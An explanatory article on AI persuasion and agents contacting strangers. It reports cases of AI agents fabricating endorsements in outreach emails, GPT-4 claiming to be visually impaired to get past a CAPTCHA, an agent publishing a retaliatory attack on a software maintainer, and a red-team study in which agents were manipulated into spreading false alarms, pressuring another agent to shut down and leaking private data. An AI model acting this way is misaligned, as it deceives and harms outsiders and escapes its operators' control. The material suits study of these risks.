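# Mass persuasion and unsolicited contact as routes to harm from AI systems

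## How an AI system could do harm by talking to people

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs or actions through messages that an AI system writes or speaks. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it and that companies turn into chatbots and assistants. A language model can run software, but most of the effects it could have beyond a computer depend on a person reading a message and acting on it, such as by paying an invoice or letting a stranger into a building.

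In 2002, before modern language models existed, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the danger that a very advanced AI, kept on a computer with no outside connection, might talk its keepers into giving it internet access. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, discusses this scenario alongside more ordinary ones, such as phishing emails and fake grassroots campaigns. Talking to AI has since become routine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, estimates that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day.

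### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A fundraiser who wants a donation can show the donor the charity's accounts and explain what the money buys. Most authors would call this rational persuasion, and the donor can check her reasons and refuse. If she invents a dying child, most would call it manipulation, which works only as long as the donor doesn't know the truth. If she threatens to send his private messages to his employer, most would call it coercion, which works without deception by making the consequences of refusing too severe.

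The word "persuasion" causes the most confusion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, identifies three uses of it in the literature. Some authors apply it to every kind of influence, including force and threats, and others only to honest argument. El-Sayed and colleagues, like Jones and Bergen, adopt a third use, which covers honest argument and manipulation but not coercion. On this definition, persuasion works through a person's own decision-making in a way that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation.

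Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He treats manipulation as separate because it bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving people. (His link for the distinction leads to El-Sayed and colleagues, who count manipulation as a kind of persuasion.) Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a broader definition that includes deception, the hijacking of attention and even the discovery of new ideologies. A claim that AI out-persuades people can therefore be true under one definition and unproven under another.

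Below, "persuasion" covers both honest and dishonest means, and "manipulation" means persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. This broad use of "persuasion" suits the evidence better, because researchers who tell a model to change someone's mind are likely to get a mixture of sound argument and tricks. Some techniques are also hard to classify as honest or dishonest, such as a one-sided selection of true facts.

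Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, set out three rival accounts: influence that bypasses reason, pressure that stops short of coercion, and trickery. Their own view, close to trickery, is that manipulation is hidden influence. An open guilt trip counts as manipulation if bypassing reason is enough, but if the influence has to be hidden, it is only a failed attempt when the target recognizes it. Blackmail is manipulation if manipulation is pressure, but it looks more like coercion under the definition that *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts, where to coerce is to restrict a person's acceptable alternatives. Blackmail requires only words, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names it as something an AI agent could attempt.

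*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. A manipulative message wrongs its target even if it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert their judgement. Whether it also leaves them worse off depends on whether it works and on what it gets them to do. In the paper's experiments, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing people's minds, so counting cues is a poor way to measure influence.

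Persuasion can also be unintentional. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of persuasion. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA and concluded in 2022 that it was sentient, though Google had not intended to convince him of this.

### Agents and messages nobody asked for

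A chatbot answers the person who opens the conversation. An AI agent takes actions by itself over many steps, so it can search for an address, write to it, wait for the reply and write again. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set four conditions for calling a system an agent. The system had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own (instructions to other software, such as an email program), change things in its surroundings as well as converse, and handle loosely worded tasks. According to the survey, a chatbot often does harm when a user acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly.

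Unsolicited contact is a message from an AI system to someone who did not ask for it or start the conversation. An agent with an email account can write to anyone with an address, while a chatbot reaches only its users. Someone who opens a chatbot has already decided to read the answers and usually knows that they come from an AI. A stranger who gets an email may delete it unread, and may not know that a machine wrote it. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they examined do not, by default, disclose to third parties that they are AI.

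Unsolicited email is not wrong in itself. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, considers a job enquiry to a stranger normal email. It defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk, where bulk means many messages with substantively identical content. A language model can write a different letter to every recipient, each with a remark about that person's own work, so a million such letters might not count as bulk under this definition.

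### Whose goal the messages serve

Harmful messages that look identical to their recipients can have different origins. In the simplest case, a person uses the system to persuade people, such as a fraudster trying to get passwords or a government trying to win votes. Jones and Bergen, like many researchers, call this misuse. The person responsible may not be the system's operator, because an outsider can hijack someone else's agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists this technique, called prompt injection, as a separate problem.

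A system can also use bad means to pursue a harmless goal set by its operator. Jones and Bergen imagine an agent that developers reward for successful restaurant bookings and that learns to get tables with false or emotional pleas. Something similar has happened on a small scale. A crowdworker asked why OpenAI's GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and the model produced a reply that described it as a visually impaired person.

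The most disputed origin is a goal that nobody gave the system. Jones and Bergen take this argument from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Developers train a model by rewarding it for completing many long and varied tasks. Money, information and influence over people help with nearly all of them, so the training rewards the model for acquiring these things whatever the task. Cotra expects this to produce power-seeking models by default. Persuasion is useful in the same way, because a system can advance almost any goal by talking a person into doing part of the work. Arguments about takeover, meaning an AI system's gaining control over decisions that people can no longer take back, build on this step. Jones and Bergen caution that flaws in the reward can also produce deceptive behaviour without any scheming, which makes this case hard to distinguish from the restaurant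 case.

The origin matters for safeguards. Closing a fraudster's account does nothing about an agent that lies on behalf of an honest customer.

### Four routes from words to damage

Whatever the origin, messages can do damage by four routes:

- Winning over one gatekeeper, a person whose approval an action needs: an agent talks an administrator into handing over a password.
- Shifting many people's beliefs: a chatbot turns thousands of voters against a candidate, one conversation at a time.
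- Recruiting people who act: an agent befriends strangers online and gets them to carry out errands whose purpose they do not know.
- Flooding a channel until real messages are lost: a public consultation receives 50,000 plausible generated letters and 300 from residents.

The routes differ in how many people the system must persuade. Flooding requires persuading no one, because just opening the letters takes up officials' time. A gatekeeper attack needs only one person to give in, and persistence can make up for weak arguments. Suppose, hypothetically, that any of 100 administrators could grant access and that each has a 1% chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent and nobody warns the others, a system that tries all of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Recruitment may need a few hundred people, which is too few to matter much in a national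 election but enough to do considerable damage as accomplices.

### From people contacted to people changed

For mass persuasion and recruitment, the number that counts is how many people end up changed. The political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply the split to chatbots, and complain that almost all research on political persuasion by AI looks only at acceptance. Add the fact that effects fade, and the steps form a simple product:

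people changed = people contacted × share who engage × persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts

An AI system's reach is the number of people it contacts. People engage when they read its messages, answer them or hold a conversation with it. Its persuasive effect is the difference in opinion or action between people who encountered its message and a comparable group who did not.

In a hypothetical example, an agent contacts 1,000,000 people and 1% of them, or 10,000, engage. The conversations raise support for a proposal among those 10,000 by 10 percentage points, a net gain of 1,000 supporters. After a month, 40% of the effect remains, so the net gain is 400 supporters.

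Doubling any term doubles the result, but some terms have more room to grow than others.

| Change to the invented example | People still changed after a month |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| The effect does not fade | 1,000 |
| Everyone who engages changes sides | 4,000 |
| Everyone contacted engages | 40,000 |

Even a perfect persuader whose effect never faded would change only 10,000 people, because the other 990,000 never took part. Low engagement limits how many people can be persuaded, however skilled the argument. Simon likewise argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Writing to more people also increases the number persuaded, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

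Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations (about 0.9% of those reached) in which the user wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, persuasion raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees of state residents by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 a month later. From these two results, they estimated that reaching 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for roughly every 2,300 people reached.

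The estimate may well be too high. It assumes that the survey effect is just as large among people who come in through an advertisement, but Chen and colleagues found the survey participants more willing to engage. The advertisement also came from a university, which tends to raise response rates. But the 0.9% figure comes from only one advertisement. An agent that writes a good first message to each person might do much better, or it might do worse once people learn to ignore such messages.

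### How studies express an effect

Unlike many published figures, the 10 points in the invented example refer to a share of people. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to talk with an AI or to do something unrelated (the control group), then ask everyone the same question. If 50% of the control group and 60% of those who talked with the AI support a proposal, the effect is 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues got their 13 points this way, after recoding answers on a five-step agreement scale as support or no support. On the original scale, the average over three related questions rose by 0.36 of a step after a chatbot conversation.

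Many studies instead measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare the averages. A 10-point rise could mean that everyone moved from 30 to 40 and is still opposed, or that one person in ten jumped from 0 to 100. Simon reports an average shift of about 10 points on such a scale in a large British study, but that number cannot be used in the chain above as the share of people who changed sides.

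Relative changes are also easy to confuse with percentage-point changes. Linch reports that an experiment with GPT-4 reduced conspiracy belief by 20%, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same experiment at 16.5 percentage points. Both figures can be right if belief started a little above 80 out of 100.

Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation on a 0–100 scale is 25, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person who talked to the AI would agree more strongly than about 66% of the control group.

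Converting effects to standard deviations hides the original units, which are worth checking. Jones and Bergen report an experiment in which vaccine messages written by GPT-3, an older model, left unvaccinated people at +0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.39 for messages from the US Centers for Disease Control. They give the effect as around 0.35 standard deviations. But the standard deviation on that scale cannot exceed 2, so a gap of 0.89 must be at least 0.44 standard deviations. One of the figures is presumably wrong or measures something else.

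Some evaluations measure the wrong thing, whatever unit they use. They have people rate how persuasive a message seems, as OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model did in 2024. Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely track how much the message actually persuades people.

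## AI agents that emailed strangers

The fullest public record of AI agents writing to strangers comes from the AI Village, an experiment the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025. Sage gives a group of agents, built on models from several companies, a shared goal, usually for a week, and publishes the transcripts. *How the AI Village works*, by co-creator Adam Binksmith, explains that each agent has its own computer, a Gmail account and access to a group chat. A server sends the model its instructions, its notes and a recent screenshot. The model returns one action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the server carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. The staff rarely intervene.

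### The kindness emails

On 22 December 2025 Binksmith told the ten agents then in the Village to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. Binksmith also asked for kindness towards a variety of people and advised the agents to work in parallel, but did not mention email. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives Binksmith's full message.

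The agents split up the work within minutes. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 took maintainers of open-source software, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro set out to fix bugs. Email was an obvious choice for agents instructed to do as much as possible, because every agent had an account, anyone with an address was a possible recipient, and the Sent folder showed that a message had gone. The agents developed a checking routine, "Law M", to prove that each email had been sent, but put much less effort into finding out whether recipients liked the emails. GPT-5.2 told the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, that no reply was needed, although the act could not count without one.

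Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day and Opus sent 11. By Christmas Day the agents had tallied 157 acts, according to a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about inaccuracies. AI Digest refers to "hundreds" of emails, so the real total could be anything from about 150 to several hundred. The recipients included Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, and craft bloggers.

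The email that became famous went to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the data behind the Village's replay page. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus noted that it had found Pike's address through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a saved change there reveals the author's email, even if their profile hides it. Six minutes later, Opus had typed a subject line and six paragraphs about Pike's career, sent the email, and checked that its Sent folder count had risen from 58 to 59. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created the languages TypeScript and Python, and it then began looking for a fourth recipient.

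The email named Claude Opus 4.5 as the sender and ended with a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Pike still wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry, though much of his post was about the AI industry's spending and its damage to the planet. Van Rossum replied with only the word "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the entire Village that spamming people is not a kindness.

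AI Digest's summary mentions only one confirmed positive response, from Laurie Blake, who runs a chair-caning business in Canada. By the rule in Binksmith's message, the agents may have achieved only one act of kindness in 157 attempts. The summary also places the two complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would be 18 minutes before Opus emailed van Rossum, according to Willison's log. The agents probably read the complaints the next day, since one agent remarked that the complaints supported Binksmith's new policy. So there is no good evidence that the agents ignored requests to stop.

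### What the organisers changed

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes later Binksmith ruled those out too. The agents complied both times, then spent the day writing a guide to doing acts of kindness that people have asked for.

Willison at first thought changing the instructions was a poor solution, because Sage could simply disable the agents' Gmail accounts. But the agents can use a computer with internet access, so one without a Gmail account could sign up for free webmail elsewhere. Sage later added a stronger check. By June 2026, an agent had to submit the recipient and text of a message before contacting a real person, and staff approved only messages that would give that person substantial value. Binksmith says the rule exists because agents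 often overestimated this value or did not consider it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. The check still relies on agents following instructions, because when staff refuse a message, the agent only receives another prompt telling it not to go ahead.

Binksmith conceded to Willison that Sage should probably have acted in the autumn, when the agents started emailing organisations. The agents were then trying to reduce global poverty and create a popular daily puzzle game. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counted about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Retellings sometimes confuse the autumn emails with the Christmas ones.

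Most of the 300 emails contained false statements, and Tekofsky traced how one of them developed. The agents had built a web tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and they offered it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and two of its staff separately turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported to the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that it had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the rejection in its own notes, eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The agents also made up user numbers and teacher testimonials for the puzzle game.

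Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning. That matters for judging the models, but a charity that believed the emails would still have been just as wrong about Heifer. All seven outreach emails that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote were truthful, while GPT-5, which also wrote seven, invented endorsements.

### A philosopher, a security expert and an investor

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received an email about his recent paper on whether AI models could detect their own consciousness or lack of it. The second paragraph disclosed that the writer was a language model, and that it was writing because the paper addressed questions it actually faced. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the sender was a 306-line program by Stanford student Alexander Yue. Yue had given a Claude model web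 access, memory that lasted between sessions and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do and who to become. It turned to philosophy papers and wrote to three researchers. Only Shevlin answered, and the program failed to read his reply.

Shevlin called the email sophisticated but did not take it as evidence of consciousness, because models learn to talk about consciousness from human writing. After he posted about it, more agents wrote to him with questions. He expects such correspondence to become normal and says he may need his own agent to filter it.

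In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first came from a self-described Claude agent that signed itself "Tenner". It had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to use the operator's identity, to forge documents or get round identity checks, or to claim to be human when someone sincerely asked. About 20 hours in, it wrote to Schneier that CAPTCHAs, distrust of its internet address and slow payment systems had stopped it, and that identity checks had never come up.

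Email had been easier, because Tenner could set up its own mail server without buying a domain name or giving a phone number, and other servers accepted six of its seven messages. Another agent, which had surveyed sign-up forms, sent Schneier the second email through an outside provider because most mail services would not accept messages from its own server. Tenner also complained that websites block bots whether or not they declare themselves, which rewards hiding. Tenner's email asked Schneier for nothing, so it is hard to see how it would have brought the wallet closer to $10. The only source for Tenner's story is the email itself. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both messages read like AI.

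The third case involves Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology that can connect to a user's email and calendar. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) contains one report, from the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, that Instinct sent one innocuous email from her account in August 2026 without checking with her. Stanton lost trust in the assistant and disconnected it from her email, and the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, a machine-written entry, overstates the case by referring to "emails" and "testers", but it identifies no documented harm. Stanton's case differs from the others because the message went out in her name, so the recipient had no reason to suspect that she hadn't approved it.

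### Who pays for a message

The AI Village, Yue's program and Tenner each combined a very open-ended goal with an easy way to contact strangers, and nothing in the goal made the agent consider the recipient's time. The kindness goal did include confirming that people were pleased, but the agents lost nothing when an email went unanswered. Instinct fits this pattern less well because an assistant works on its user's errands, but it too could contact strangers without a reliable check before sending.

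Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, argues that a user who lets an agent delete files cannot reliably limit it to deleting them when that makes sense, so the safe course is to give it only files that nobody needs. Engineers call this kind of closed-off environment a sandbox, and an agent that can email real people is no longer confined to one.

Shane once got six emails from an agent within a minute. An agent that kept up that rate for 24 hours would send 6 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 emails. If each took 30 seconds to read, they would take up 72 hours of other people's time, or nine eight-hour working days. This is an upper figure for a single sender, because Shane saw a burst and Gmail would cut off an ordinary account well before 8,640 messages.

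The Christmas emails went out far more slowly. Opus sent them by clicking and typing in Gmail's ordinary web page, and its emails to Hejlsberg, van Rossum and Pike left about 15 minutes apart. If each email took 30 seconds to read, 157 emails would take less than 80 minutes in total, so Binksmith had some grounds for calling the wasted time "pretty minimal".

At this pace, the emails weren't cheap to send. Binksmith puts the Village's running costs in 2026 at around $10,000 a month, for more than 15 agents that each work 20 hours a week. That is very roughly $8 per agent per hour. At four emails an hour, each email costs about $2, which is probably more than half a minute of the reader's time is worth. At six emails a minute and the same hourly cost, each costs about two cents. The imbalance between sender and reader therefore depends heavily on how fast the agent can send, and direct access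 to an email program speeds up sending by removing most of the clicking.

Reading time also doesn't account for Pike's anger, which was about much more than losing half a minute, or for the work created by messages that recipients have to act on. Willison (2026) criticised a later experiment in which an agent sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders, and took up police time with a faulty diagram.

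The harm in these cases has mostly been annoyance and false statements, except when one agent publicly attacked a software maintainer. The emails show that current agents can find a stranger's address, even a partly hidden one, and write a message specific enough to get a reply from a philosopher. JayJay's *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* describes how, in August 2026, two agents picked one comment from a Hacker News thread of more than a thousand, looked up its author's address and offered their services. Both volunteered that they were AI, but a dishonest agent could find targets the same way.

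### Ordinary spam, or something else

One Hacker News commenter called the Pike affair manufactured outrage over a thank-you email that was no worse than the pointless messages relatives send. Another, davorak, answered that the email was spam rather than a thank-you, because nobody had decided to thank Pike.

Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. The kindness emails are a borderline case under this definition, because the one to Pike was about Pike's own work. But people can also send tailored mass email without giving an agent an open-ended goal. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) describes a sharp rise in promotional emails that look as if someone told an AI to find 500 people who might promote a project and write to each of them. Sloan considers these worse than sending everyone the same email, because they fake an interest in the recipient. In these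 cases, though, a person chose both to advertise and to use email.

Willison objects to the Village because he thinks humans should decide whether to contact a stranger. Taken literally, this would also rule out a lot of ordinary mail, such as newsletters, since their publishers don't decide to send each copy. A better distinction is that a newsletter's publisher has chosen the text and approved some way of building the list, while in the Village no person had chosen the recipients or the words, or even decided to send emails.

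A spammer who invents a charity's endorsement knows it is false, but Sage's staff discovered the Heifer claims only after the agents had sent them. It can also be hard to know whom to blame. Willison saw people direct their outrage at Anthropic, whose model's name was on the email but which had no part in the experiment. Yue took most of a month to come forward as the person behind Shevlin's correspondent. The Village agents did stop as soon as Binksmith told them to, whereas a commercial spammer has a financial reason to carry on.

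The people who run the agents remain responsible for what they do. By December, Sage had already seen its agents email false claims to strangers while pursuing two quite different goals. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky accepts that the spam and fabrications were foreseeable, though their severity and form were not.

Willison's remedy is for operators to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. But since August 2026, Claude users have been able to turn on a setting that lets it send, answer and forward Gmail messages without their approving each one, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), which listed no actual incidents at the time.

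## The agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer

Unlike the AI Village's agents, which irritated strangers they were trying to please, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun set out to shame a stranger in February 2026. Its target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and a change reaches them only if a maintainer like Shambaugh accepts it. He told the story in four blog posts, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The AI Incident Database reproduces the first.

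### A rejected speed-up

The agent had proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three files. In the agent's own test, the change cut the time for an operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to stand behind every contribution. Hoodline (2026) reports that the project also forbids automated posting of AI output, to protect reviewers' time.

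This task was also meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to code it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers decided only later that the gain varied too much between machines to be worth having, so the agent was right to complain that nobody had rejected its code on technical grounds.

The agent described its next steps in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his speed improvements. One had improved speed by only 25%, which the agent took as proof of hypocrisy. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it under the closed request. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and said he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to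 Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

The second post lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and to consider appealing to other maintainers. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

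### How much of it was the agent's idea

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools and can keep it working unattended. Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack, and Shambaugh published extracts from their statement. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, blog about its work and set its own reminders. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

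When the agent reported someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says their only response to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which taken literally contradicts this, but the context makes a missing "not" much more likely. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

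They also shared SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can rewrite. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. It contains no instruction to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training. The file encouraged confrontation, but its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole", which prohibits an attack like this one.

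Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the lines with mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and one about the "1st ammendment". Many other lines read like AI writing, and the agent may have added some of them. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had entered the file or changed. That is hard to reconcile with the misspelled "ammendment" in the free speech line. The line that begins "Don't stand down" is the only one in the published file with curly apostrophes, which Shambaugh elsewhere treats as a sign that the operator wrote their statement in a word processor. Models can produce curly apostrophes too, so they are only a hint, but together with the misspelling they suggest that the operator wrote both of the lines that best explain the attack.

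Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person pretended to be an agent at 5%. His best-known evidence is the activity log, in which he found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack 8 hours in. A person could hardly have done this by hand, but the operator would have needed only a moment to type "write a post about him". In an interview, Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026), Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. The speed and style of the writing likewise show that a model wrote the post, but don't rule out that someone asked for it.

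The evidence that the operator was hands-off therefore comes mostly from the operator's own account and from what happened afterwards. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which suggests that the operator didn't want to cause trouble. The agent also commented that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident, but Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

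Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that the case is unproven, and it will probably remain so. The operator has deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). The operator is anonymous, has a reason to play down their part and could have invented the file. Shambaugh's 75% estimate still seems reasonable, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues overstate the evidence in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) when they present the attack, without qualification, as an autonomous agent's attempt to coerce a maintainer.

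Whether or not the operator ordered the attack, they gave an agent the means to publish claims about a named person without anyone checking them, and they are responsible for the result. Shambaugh could not find out who the operator was. He told Weiss that tracing them would take subpoenas to GitHub and then to an email provider, and might still fail.

Shambaugh also argues that the degree of autonomy makes little difference to everyone else. But it affects how many agents might do this. If the operator ordered the attack, the risk comes from people who want to harass someone. If not, it comes from anyone who runs an agent carelessly, which is probably a much larger group. Shambaugh says this kind of software has reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

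### Shaming as a form of pressure

The request stayed closed after the attack, and Shambaugh told Weiss that the post hadn't bothered him personally. The agent's log contains no record of an offer to remove the post in return for accepting the code, so the attack looks more like retaliation than an attempt to bargain. Accepting the code would have done little damage, because it was only meant to make matplotlib faster.

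But a maintainer who expects a public attack after every refusal has a reason to accept the next change, which could be malicious. In a UK government test later that year, a model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer.

Shambaugh was also an unusually difficult target. He knew the author was an agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers, companies that sell such details, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He believes the same kind of attack would work today on "the right person", and asks what an agent could make someone do if it found a real secret. Nobody has shown this yet, but attacking can take less effort than responding. By its own account, the agent took two hours to go from submitting the code to publishing the attack, and the operator may not have spent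 any time on it.

Shambaugh called the agent's post defamatory on his blog, but a month later he told Weiss that it wasn't libelous, because the untrue parts did no material damage to his reputation. Gizmodo covered the incident under the headline *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*. The agent had, after all, published one angry post about a decision that Shambaugh really had made.

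Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, which is the only figure on how readers responded. Most of those comments were in places that linked directly to the agent's blog, while people who had read Shambaugh's account or the full GitHub discussion tended to side with him. He concluded that the agent's post had persuaded large numbers of people.

That is possible, but the figure can't show it. Commenters are a small, opinionated minority of readers, and some of them probably already thought that projects should judge code without asking who wrote it. A site that links to the agent's blog may also attract different readers from one that links to Shambaugh's. Measuring the post's persuasive effect would take a randomised experiment. The comments do show that some people will publicly defend an AI-written attack on an unknown volunteer within days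 of its publication.

Shambaugh worries more about readers who come across the post later. If he applies for a job, the employer might ask a chatbot to assess his application, and the chatbot might find the post and report that he is prejudiced. When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, they often ended the conversation, which he attributed to their safety filters. Readers of his blog suggested that Claude, at least, stopped because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes the model refuse to continue. Either way, his experiment did not show what a chatbot would tell an employer.

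False information about Shambaugh did spread by another route, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to him that its reporter's AI tool had made up. Ars retracted the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect. Neither was true of the agent or its anonymous operator.

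### Testing how readily agents harm outsiders

One incident is weak evidence of how other agents would behave. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents running on the same OpenClaw software. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, and access to files and the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them misbehave.

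The study does not measure how often such agents fail. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures were possible, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice by letting people other than the owner talk to the agents directly.

The case closest to Rathbun's took place after the two weeks had ended. Shapira took on the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash, opened a new private channel and reported an emergency: someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. Shapira told Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others, and tried to post about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there happened to be suspended. Within minutes, several of the study's participants were asking Shapira about the message. (The name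 is Hebrew for "wicked Haman", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the message didn't defame a living person.)

Shapira provoked all of this by inventing the accusation, posing as the owner and ordering Ash to spread the message. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, Rathbun chose its own target, did the research and decided to publish.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution", a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher added a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent manipulative emails to one of them. Ash refused to follow the day's instructions about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied in every case. The researcher also added a list of banned members to the document, which led Ash to remove people from a Discord server.

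The agents also gave away private information. A researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for a Social Security number contained in an email, and it refused. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided the number along with bank and medical details. The details were fictional.

The least provoked harm, which was also milder, came when Ash published an account of its first week of emailing people and named six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues say Ash did this autonomously, although they place it in an episode in which the owner had asked for a public summary of the previous day.

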